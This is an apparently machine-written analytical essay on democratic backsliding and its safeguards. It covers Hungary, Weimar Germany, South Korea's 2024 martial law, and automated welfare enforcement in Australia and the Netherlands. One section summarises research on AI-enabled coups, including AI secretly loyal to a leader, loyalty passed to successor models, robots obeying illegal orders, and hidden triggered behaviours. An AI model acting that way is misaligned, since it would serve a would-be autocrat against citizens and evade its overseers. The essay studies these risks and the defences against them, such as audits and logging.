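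The age limit removed four judges from the Constitutional Court, including its president, Polt, who had come from the prosecutor's office. Parliament has since elected six new members. Parliament had chosen Polt as president, but the judges chose his successor, Pál Sonnevend, from among the new members on 2 November. Sonnevend is a law professor who co-wrote a 2015 study of the constitution as a tool of everyday party politics. Fidesz disputed Polt's removal and therefore called Sonnevend's nomination illegitimate, according to 444's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság elnöke, a testület iránti bizalom helyreállítását ígéri* (2026), although the Fidesz politician Tibor Navracsics called Sonnevend an excellent candidate.

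The new government has left some Orbán-era officials and laws in place. In October Magyar was still calling on the head of the State Audit Office to resign and predicting that the head of the competition authority would leave, according to Vedomosti's *Мадьяр призвал к отставке еще нескольких руководителей в Венгрии* (2026). That month parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the bans on LGBTQ content. Human Rights Watch warned that the bill left in place other provisions used to prohibit Pride, according to Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026). Repealing the content bans does not by itself remove the power to use facial recognition to identify people.

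In early December the Constitutional Court struck down parts of Tisza's law on state assets, partly because they restricted minority investors' rights without justification. Magyar replied that oligarchs were lobbying everywhere and that his government would "put an end to this matter" within days, as Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar* reports. The ruling could be obstruction by judges from the old era or a sign that the court can again rule against a government. Whether parliament rewrites the law to meet the court's objections or overrides them will be better evidence of the court's power than the ruling itself.

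Magyar's method is open to objection because he removed judges by changing their retirement age and gave Polt only weeks between the amendment and his departure on 1 September. The EU court criticised similar abruptness in 2012. The cases differ in scale, and Tisza restored an earlier age limit rather than setting a new one. But the government again gained seats to fill, and the new judges will serve nine years. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) calls the removal of Sulyok and Polt perilous but necessary. Magyar also wants a new constitution, according to Stan (2026) in *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria*. The two-thirds rule would not stop Tisza from writing it alone.

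### Fidesz's defence

Fidesz maintains that voters gave it a mandate and that each step had a basis in law. It won four elections in a row, with a two-thirds majority each time. The constitution it replaced was a heavily amended communist text from 1949 whose preamble described it as temporary. When the EU objected to the judges' retirement, Hungary changed the law. XpatLoop's column *EU Says Law On Retirement Of Judges Now OK In Hungary* (2013), which took the government's side, compared the dispute to hundreds of other EU cases and argued that its outcome showed the existing procedure worked. The best evidence for the defence is that Orbán lost the 2026 election and left office, which showed that Hungarians could still remove him by voting.

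Fidesz's claim to a mandate is weaker than it appears from the election results. The party had not campaigned on a new constitution in 2010, and it never put the Fundamental Law to a referendum. In 2014 it won two-thirds of the seats with 45 percent of the list vote, under electoral rules its majority had rewritten.

The claim that these changes were legal is mostly true under Hungarian law, but it proves little when one party can change the law to permit whatever it does. In December 2012 the Constitutional Court annulled a set of constitutional provisions because parliament had passed them in the wrong form. Three months later parliament put many of them into the Fundamental Law and barred the court from reviewing the content of amendments. Each step was public, but nobody outside the governing party could reject it. The claim is wrong where European law applied, since two European courts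 found that Hungary had broken that law.

Tisza has a better claim to a mandate because it campaigned on dismantling Orbán's system, but it has done no better at winning support outside its own party. Fidesz boycotted the vote on the July amendment, which passed by 139 to 6.

### How many countries are moving away from democracy

The most widely cited figures come from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. The number becoming less democratic peaked at 50 in 2021. The fall since then does not necessarily mean that democracy is recovering, because a country also leaves the list once its government has built a stable autocracy.

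V-Dem asks experts to score features of each country's politics, such as censorship and the fairness of elections, and a statistical model combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. A decline begins when a country's electoral democracy score falls by more than 0.01 in a year. It counts as an episode of "autocratization" once the falls add up to more than 0.1. The higher threshold screens out noise, but V-Dem therefore recognises some declines years late and then backdates them.

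Among current declines that did not follow a recent period of democratization, Hungary's was the largest. On a broader index that includes courts and civil liberties, it lost 0.451 points after 2009. Since 2018, V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not free or fair enough for it to count as a democracy. The United States lost 0.218 points in two years, while Hungary under Orbán took more than four years to fall that far. These figures predate Hungary's 2026 election.

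The main criticism of the scores is that they depend on experts' judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that gloomy news about democracy may lead experts to mark countries down, but they do not rule out another explanation, that leaders have turned to subtler methods that simple indicators miss. V-Dem's defenders reply that tests have found no systematic pessimism among its experts, and that supposedly objective indicators also involve hidden judgements.

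The criticism applies more to the global count than to Hungary, where the laws and dismissals are documented. A measure based on whether incumbents lose elections would have shown no decline when the judges retired in 2012, and it would have scored Hungary as healthy in April 2026, before parliament had repealed any of Orbán's laws.

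## Emergency rule in Germany and South Korea, and what changes when AI replaces officials

Hungary kept holding elections during its years of emergency decrees, and the opposition eventually won one, but Germany's emergency rule ended in dictatorship. From 1930 the German president increasingly replaced ordinary laws with decrees, and in 1933 Adolf Hitler used the same power to destroy his opponents. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and had to lift it after about six hours. Both constitutions let a majority of the legislature cancel emergency measures, so this power alone cannot explain why South Korea's democracy survived and Germany's did not. Emergency rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and advanced AI might end that need.

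### Article 48 and rule by decree

The Weimar Republic was Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933. Article 48 of its constitution let the president take the measures necessary to restore public safety and order when they were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty and free speech. He had to report each measure to the Reichstag, the elected parliament, and withdraw it if the Reichstag demanded this. But another article let him dissolve the Reichstag, and the country then had up to 60 days to elect a new one.

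After Germany's coalition government collapsed in March 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg appointed chancellors who lacked a parliamentary majority, according to a text from the Dutch Museum de Fundatie. That July the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against a bill to raise taxes and cover the deficit. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's government then enacted a modified version by decree. The Reichstag annulled the decree on 18 July by 236 votes to 221, according to the timeline in Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*. Brüning had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag, and the government issued the law by decree again.

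The election that followed in September raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats feared what another election would bring, so they stopped voting to annul Brüning's decrees. These are the usual counts of laws and decrees for the period:

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

Counts of the decrees vary (the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* gives 60 for 1932), but the trend is the same either way.

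This was drift, because governments used a power meant for public disorder to set taxes and cut wages. They could argue for this because the economy was collapsing, the parties could not form a majority, and lawyers had accepted economic decrees since the hyperinflation of 1923. But each year of decrees gave the parties less reason to compromise on laws.

In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to depose the elected government of Prussia, the state where about three-fifths of Germans lived, and took over its police. The Prussian ministers went to court instead of resisting. Three months later the court ruled that Papen could not strip them of all their rights as a government, but it left him in control of the administration.

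### From the Reichstag fire to the Enabling Act

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, at the head of a coalition with conservatives, and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended personal liberty, free speech, assembly and the privacy of mail and telephones until further notice. It also let the national government take over the states. Police arrested thousands of Communists and held them without trial.

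Even under these conditions, the Nazis won only 43.9 percent of the vote on 5 March. They and their conservative allies held 340 of the 647 seats, a majority but not the two-thirds they needed to change the constitution. Hitler then proposed the Enabling Act. Article 1 lets the cabinet pass laws itself, and under Article 2 these laws "do not have to adhere to the constitution" (translation from CSU Stanislaus' *German History Sources*).

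The Reichstag voted on 23 March in an opera house full of Nazi stormtroopers. The government had barred the Communists and kept some Social Democrats away, according to *Enabling Act of 1933*, an archived encyclopedia article. All the Social Democrats present voted against the act, which passed by 444 to 94. Even if no deputies had been arrested or barred, and every Communist and Social Democrat had voted no, 444 votes would still have exceeded two-thirds of all the seats. Hitler needed the Catholic Centre Party and smaller parties, which voted yes out of fear and because he had given them assurances.

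The act had a four-year time limit. A Reichstag made up of Nazis and their guests renewed it in 1937 and 1939.

Hitler's government also changed who enforced its orders. In February 1933 Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian police, enrolled about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly from Nazi paramilitary groups. A law in April let ministers dismiss Jewish civil servants and political opponents. Most other officials kept working.

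### The night of 3 December 2024

South Korea's president may declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. He must notify the National Assembly, and he must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demand it. He cannot dissolve the Assembly.

President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, faced an opposition-controlled Assembly that had tried to impeach many of his officials and was cutting his budget. The main events of the night were as follows.

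| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:17 | Yoon told a hastily assembled group of ministers about his plan, in a meeting of about five minutes |
| 22:27 | He declared martial law on television and accused the opposition of "anti-state" activity |
| 22:30 | Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun warned commanders by video that he would punish disobedience |
| 22:53 | Yoon telephoned a deputy director of the intelligence service and asked him to help arrest politicians |
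| 23:00 | A military decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 00:12 | Soldiers tried to enter the Assembly by the back door |
| 00:36 | Soldiers broke windows and got into the building |
| 00:48 | The Assembly opened an emergency session |
| 00:50 | Yoon and Kim ordered two generals to break into the chamber and drag the members out |
| 01:02 | All 190 members present voted to lift martial law |
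| 01:11 | The troops began to withdraw |
| 04:30 | The cabinet lifted martial law |

The motion needed 151 of the Assembly's 300 members. Of the 190 who voted for it, eighteen belonged to Yoon's party. Police had closed the gates, and some members climbed the fence to get in. Citizens crowded around the building and blocked military vehicles, while the Assembly's staff piled furniture against the doors.

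### Who refused, and who obeyed

Refusal by officials means that soldiers or civil servants decline to carry out an order they think unlawful, or delay doing so. Some of this happened before the troops arrived that night. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations chief in the command that guards Seoul, delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because he could not confirm the purpose of the flight. The members voted less than half an hour after soldiers entered the building, so this delay may have decided the outcome.

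Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the same command testified that his superior had told him to pull lawmakers out of the building. He instead told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Counterintelligence troops on their way to seize election computers drove slowly and stopped at rest areas, and some soldiers passed the time eating noodles in a convenience store. Hong Jang-won, the intelligence official Yoon had telephoned, would not help with the arrests, partly because his service lacked the means to carry them out.

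Much of this evidence comes from the officers' own testimony, and people who may face prosecution have reason to stress their reluctance. Many others obeyed. The national police chief said he had ignored a request to track down politicians, but he had also ordered the blockade of the Assembly. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* describes how Yoon's bodyguards used barricades to stop investigators from arresting him in January 2025. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* adds that they also used barbed wire and had practised forming human chains. Investigators arrested him on 15 January, when many of the guards no longer resisted.

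### Removal and punishment

Yoon's party blocked the first attempt to impeach him. The motion needed 200 votes, and it failed on 7 December because most of the party's legislators boycotted the session. A week later 204 legislators, including at least 12 from his party, voted to impeach him, which suspended his powers while the Constitutional Court considered the case.

The court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none, with no dissent on the merits (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Acting Chief Justice Moon Hyung-bae read out its reasons, which appear in English as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025). Yoon had argued that the opposition was paralysing the state and that he had declared martial law only as a warning. The judges agreed that the Assembly's 22 impeachment motions raised concerns, but only two impeachment trials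 were under way when he declared martial law, and the budget was still under review. They held that nothing he cited amounted to the emergency the constitution requires, and that a warning is not a lawful purpose for martial law.

Criminal courts have since imposed long sentences, though most are still open to appeal:

- For insurrection, a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026. It found that he had used troops and police to seize legislative power and meant to rule unchecked for a "considerable period", according to Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026)).
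- For bypassing ministers, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term on 9 July 2026. That was the first final judgment against him, as the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports.
- For sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). His lawyers say the flights answered North Korean balloons.

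The courts also punished people who helped him. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) lists prison sentences of 15 years for the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and 30 years for Kim Yong-hyun. In October an appeal court shortened the former justice minister's 25-year sentence but upheld his conviction for taking part in the insurrection. The judges reasoned that a man with his career must have known martial law was unconstitutional. Such rulings give future officials a personal reason to refuse similar orders.

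### What differed between the two countries

Germany's legislature voted to cancel an emergency measure in July 1930, and South Korea's did the same in December 2024. President Hindenburg could respond by dissolving the Reichstag, whereas President Yoon could stop the Assembly only by force. The Korean members, including some from the president's party, also wanted to defend their institution. In Germany, by contrast, the Nazis and Communists, who both opposed the republic, together won more than half the seats in the Reichstag in July 1932.

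Korea's Constitutional Court could remove a president, and did so within four months of his impeachment. The German court of 1932 let Papen keep most of the power he had seized in Prussia. Public resistance also differed. Koreans, many of them old enough to remember the military rule of the 1980s, reached the Assembly within an hour or two. German unions considered a general strike when Papen took over Prussia but decided against it, with about six million people out of work.

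German officials had once refused orders on a large scale. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Most army commanders would not fight the rebels, but workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up within a week. The same constitution failed in 1933, so its text alone does not explain the different outcomes.

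Two cases chosen for their opposite outcomes cannot show how much each factor mattered. The cases also differ in many other ways, including the Depression, the strength of the Nazi movement and the speed of events. The factors also depended on each other. Korean legislators could vote because soldiers were slow, and soldiers may have hesitated because citizens and cameras surrounded them. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". The court's finding is good evidence that refusal mattered in Korea, but it doesn't show that the vote would have failed without it, or that refusal would have saved the Weimar Republic.

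The comparison mainly rules out simple answers. The July 1930 vote shows that a legislature's right to cancel decrees is not enough if the executive can dismiss the legislature. The Enabling Act's time limit proved as weak as the expiry dates on Hungary's emergency powers, and for the same reason.

### How AI could replace cooperation

Kapp and Yoon both failed partly because people they needed refused to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation in three ways.

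**Open loyalty to one leader.** A government replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey its leader. Nobody has to be planning a coup when this happens. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat rushes to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

A company's chief executive, or someone else with access, could train an AI system to be secretly loyal to him while it appears to serve its users. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, each generation could pass this loyalty to the next until a compromised system reaches the armed forces. Researchers have already trained models to hide a behaviour until a trigger appears. But according to the paper, such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and hiding it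 in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult.

**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials with far better AI than everyone else could use it to hack military systems, design weapons in secret or plan a takeover that looks legal. This could happen even if the army had not deployed any AI.

The argument rests on some observations about the past and present. Rulers have always depended on other people, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, and a small number of companies build frontier AI. The rest is mostly forecast:

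1. AI will surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots will be able to replace soldiers fully.
2. Competition will push governments and armies to deploy these systems widely, despite the danger.
3. Leaders will succeed in making the systems loyal to them, or inspectors will fail to find hidden loyalties.
4. Access to the best systems will narrow as costs rise and AI speeds up its own development.

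The second and third forecasts concern political choices as much as technology, so governments can still prevent them from coming true. The routes depend on different combinations of forecasts. For example, exclusive access to AI could be dangerous even without robot soldiers, but that danger would not arise if several independent groups had equally good AI. Forethought supports the forecasts mainly with trends and invented scenarios, which show how a coup might happen but not how likely it is.

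AI could remove some opportunities for refusal well before it could replace soldiers, so some of the danger would arrive earlier than the full argument implies. Kim Yong-hyun wanted the locations of 14 people for possible arrest, and his subordinates had to ask the police and the intelligence service for help. A system that searched phone records and street cameras could have found many of them without Hong's cooperation, and it would have removed his excuse that he lacked the means. Soldiers could still have refused to drag 190 people out of a chamber, because such a system could not have done that for them.

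### Replies to the argument

AI systems can leave better records than human conspirators. Yoon's Supreme Court conviction covered an order to delete records from secure military phones, and a log stored with several independent bodies would be harder to erase. Forethought itself recommends logging and audits for hidden loyalties. But an auditor needs access to the model and its training data, and may need AI as capable as the developer's. Audits also work best before deployment. The vote that decided South Korea's crisis came less than three hours after the declaration, too soon for anyone to review a log.

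Developers could also build AI that refuses unlawful orders, an idea known as law-following AI. Such a system would need judgement to recognise which orders are unlawful. Yoon's decree looked like law and came from the commander-in-chief, so an AI that treated every formal decree as valid would have helped close the Assembly.

Officials have often obeyed unlawful orders. Most German civil servants served Hitler, and South Korean police blockaded their own parliament. An AI system that reliably refused such orders would do better than they did. But human officials decide separately, so a leader cannot be sure which of them will obey, and a few refusals in the right place can be enough to stop an order. Copies of one AI model would tend to decide alike, so if someone corrupted the model, every copy might obey. Using models from several developers would restore some of the variety found among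 human officials, unless the models shared the same flaw.

Finally, a leader's rivals would have AI too. Forethought agrees that this would help and recommends sharing powerful systems with auditors, AI safety institutes and legislators from more than one party. It doubts that this balance will arise by itself, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them and may never release the most dangerous ones. An opposition party with a strong model could expose a hidden loyalty or a legal trick, but it could not stop armed robots already under the president's command.

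## Automated welfare enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands

Governments have already taken officials out of some welfare decisions. From 2015, Australia billed welfare recipients for debts calculated by a method that its social security law did not allow, and it soon automated most of the process. The Dutch tax authority used software to choose which parents' childcare benefits to check, and it reclaimed whole years of benefits over small errors. Both countries took years to stop, even though they had independent courts, a free press and an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against the government).

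### Robodebt and income averaging

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers may report pay to the tax office for a whole year. The welfare department had long compared the two sets of records by computer and found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious and asked employers for exact pay details when necessary.

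The scheme the press named Robodebt was meant to pursue far more mismatches with far fewer staff. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, explains the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The scheme sent people a letter telling them to go online and confirm or correct their employer's figure for their earnings. If they did not reply, could not explain the mismatch or simply agreed with the figure, the software divided the earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

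Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. She is entitled to every payment. But if her employer reports the A$26,000 as income for the full year, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those when she had no work. Under rules invented for this example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The software therefore calculates that she should have received only A$50 for each fortnight on benefits and owes the other A$450, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme could add a 10 percent penalty to this false debt.

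Averaging income over a year is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, found in an analysis for the Royal Commission that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter. In Austaxpolicy, he gives the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The department had reason to expect that most people would not correct the figures. Only about 40 percent made contact during the 2015 pilots. Some letters went to old addresses, and staff left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although it told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

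### The missing legal advice

The Department of Human Services proposed Robodebt, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying policy and law. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, a June 2014 Human Services minute did not list legislation as a barrier. Later that year, lawyers at Social Services warned that the statute required officials to use actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be unlawful.

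Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed a February 2015 minute advising ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, and agreed that the departments should work on the change. By 3 March the draft Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission pointed out that a lawful version would have had to change people's entitlements retroactively, which parliament and the public would certainly have resisted.

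In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, concluded in a draft opinion that income averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. Unlike the American lawyers who stretched surveillance law to fit what the executive wanted, the Australian government's lawyers correctly identified the problem, but officials kept their advice from the people who could have acted on it.

### Refunds and blame in Australia

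According to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*, the Australian government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). The present government puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

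In 2020 the Australian government promised refunds and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. Most of that sum was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. The Royal Commission later found more evidence of what officials had known, and the victims' lawyers reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that officials had been dishonest and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. She referred him and five officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the NACC declined to investigate in 2024 because it thought it was unlikely to find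 significant new evidence. An inspector then found that the NACC's head should have stayed out of the decision because he was closely associated with one of the six people referred. An independent reviewer reconsidered the case, and the NACC opened an investigation in 2025.

In March 2026 NACC found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled the other department while it was preparing the Cabinet paper, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions the investigators had obtained. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that 39 witnesses testified in private. The findings on Morrison differ partly because the Royal Commission judged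 how well he did his job as a minister, whereas NACC had to decide whether he was corrupt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, pay part of the cost themselves and may have to prove their entitlement later. For years the tax authority's benefits office interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share lost the whole year's benefit.

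Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that childcare costs €10,000, of which the state pays €8,000 and a mother pays only €1,900 of the €2,000 she owes. A proportional rule would entitle her to 80 percent of the €9,900 actually paid, or €7,920, so she would return €80. Under the all-or-nothing rule that the Dutch tax office applied, she had to return the full €8,000. The office could demand repayment for several years at once, and it refused ordinary instalment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

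From 2013 the office also used a risk-scoring model trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications by their likelihood of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores without being shown the reasons for them. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although foreigners living legally in the country could qualify for the benefit. If officials had looked harder for mistakes by foreigners in the past, the model could learn that pattern and flag more foreigners. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

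Many families came under suspicion without the model. After reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs had claimed Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher action, and special teams began investigating childcare agencies. In 2014 the office stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, before establishing that they had done anything wrong.

De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes one mother's case, which reached a court in The Hague in 2026. The office had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It took part of the money from her housing and health benefits. From 2017 it also seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had twice lost a home because of the debts, and the state did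 not dispute this.

Sandra Palmen, a government lawyer, also told the office in a March 2017 memo that its treatment of the Eindhoven families was wrong and that it should compensate them, but her superiors set the memo aside. She is now the state secretary in charge of compensation.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, a report that blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also the legislators who had passed a harsh law and the judges who had upheld its application. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 and stayed on as a caretaker government. Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he remained prime minister until 2024.

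### What the software caused

Officials could have averaged incomes by hand, and in 2015 they ran a manual version of Robodebt, but only software could handle the 866,857 reviews that the government planned for the first three benefit years alone. Automation also removed the person who might have noticed that someone had been out of work for months. It introduced errors too, deleting income that people had already declared and counting some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. But officials chose the unlawful rule, and programmers could have built the same system to send mismatches to staff instead of raising debts.

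Australian officials had few chances to delay Robodebt, unlike the South Korean soldiers who stalled on the night of martial law. Colleen Taylor, who worked in the department, raised concerns about the scheme in 2017, but it could continue issuing debts without her agreement.

The Dutch software affected which parents were checked, and the nationality indicator made that selection discriminatory. The all-or-nothing rule determined how much parents owed, so a fair model would still have ruined families, though a different set of them. If repayment had been proportional, the biased model would still have been unlawful, but most of the foreigners it singled out would have owed little or nothing.

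Ministers had similar motives in both countries. Australian ministers wanted savings, and the package that included Robodebt was expected to bring in A$1.7 billion over five years. Dutch ministers wanted to show that they were stopping fraud. In Australia, the government broke a sound law. Responsibility is harder to assign in the Netherlands, because the country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing rule as law.

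### When each safeguard acted

| Safeguard | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Heavy criticism by the end of 2016 | Main investigations from 2018 |
| Tribunals and administrative courts | Tribunal overturned individual debts from 2017 | Highest court rejected the repayment rule in October 2019 |
| Ombudsman | Report in April 2017 | Report in August 2017 |
| Parliament | Senate inquiry in 2017 | Committee report in December 2020 |
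| Ordinary courts | Government conceded a case in November 2019 | Ruling on children's claims in November 2026 |

Australia's tribunal recognised the error early. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that it struck down averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, and the department did not appeal to the level where decisions were published, so each ruling helped one person without alerting others. By contrast, the Dutch Council of State, the highest administrative court in these cases, repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing rule, and lower courts followed its rulings. In October 2019 it reversed its position and decided that the same statute allowed proportional repayment. It later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too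 long.

The ombudsmen acted quickly enough but had too little power or information. Australia's ombudsman, whose investigation Wilson misled, mainly recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, and did not declare averaging unlawful. The Dutch ombudsman recommended compensation for the Eindhoven families, but he could not order it, and the government refused.

Robodebt's victims often had debts of a few thousand dollars, too little to justify a federal lawsuit without free legal help. When legal aid lawyers brought a first test case in early 2019, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, leaving the court little to decide. A second case succeeded that November, when the government agreed to court orders declaring the debt unlawful. By then, the Solicitor-General had advised that the government could not defend averaging.

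Parliaments had authority over both schemes but acted slowly when the government resisted. The Australian Senate's first inquiry recommended suspending Robodebt, but the government ignored the recommendation. The Royal Commission began only after Labor, which had promised one, won the 2022 election. In the Netherlands, Pieter Omtzigt, a member of a governing party, and Renske Leijten, an opposition socialist, pressed ministers for years and received incomplete answers. Omtzigt persisted even though legislators usually protect their own side, and few of his colleagues joined him at first.

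Journalists reported the Australian errors within months of the national launch, but publicity alone did not stop the scheme. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. Dutch parents had more trouble getting attention, since many did not know that others had received similar demands. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws connected their cases.

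### Compensation in the Netherlands

By early 2026, about 69,000 people had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and about 7,400 people had objections pending, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 parents had claimed further damages, for example for a lost home or job, and 3,300 had received them. One committee would have needed 15 years to clear its queue of 9,000 parents, so the government asked those parents to switch to faster routes that pay mostly standard amounts.

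Standard amounts save time but fit individual losses badly. Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects that they treat a parent who was in trouble for two years the same as one who was in trouble for sixteen. Even the faster routes are behind schedule. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. One foundation that handles claims finishes about 300 a month and needs to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). A bill described in Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) would set clearer steps and deadlines for municipal support.

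In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims of the scandal. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the compensation. If *NRC*'s sources are right, no more than about 23,000 of the roughly 43,000 recognised parents were victims.

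The state's liability may also grow. The mother in the Hague case received €197,092, and her three children each received between €6,000 and €8,000 from a separate scheme. On 25 November the court ruled that the state must also compensate the children for their actual damage, because it could have foreseen the harm to the whole family and gave their interests too little weight. The court called the case exceptional, so other children will not automatically win. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have put parliamentary questions about the ruling to the state secretary (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

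### Correction after years of harm

These cases are good evidence that democracies can correct themselves. Both governments gave up their methods after legal defeats, paid large sums and submitted to inquiries that published damning findings about people in power. A new Australian government had an electoral reason to expose its predecessor's wrongdoing. More unusually, Dutch members of parliament exposed a cabinet that was still in office.

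But going from the first legal warning to the end of averaging took about five years in Australia, and correction took longer in the Netherlands. Political responsibility did little lasting harm to the leaders' careers, since Morrison became prime minister in 2018 and Rutte kept the job. The inquiries cover only the failures that somebody exposed, so they cannot show how many smaller ones continue because the victims are fewer or have no lawyer.

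The same delay in correcting a mistaken policy harms more people when enforcement is automated. At the old rate of about 20,000 reviews a year, five years of a mistaken policy would have affected about 100,000 files. Robodebt raised false or unproven debts against more than four times as many people. The evidence suggests that these states could repair an injustice once it had become a scandal, but that their ordinary safeguards were too slow to prevent it.

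### New rules on automated decisions

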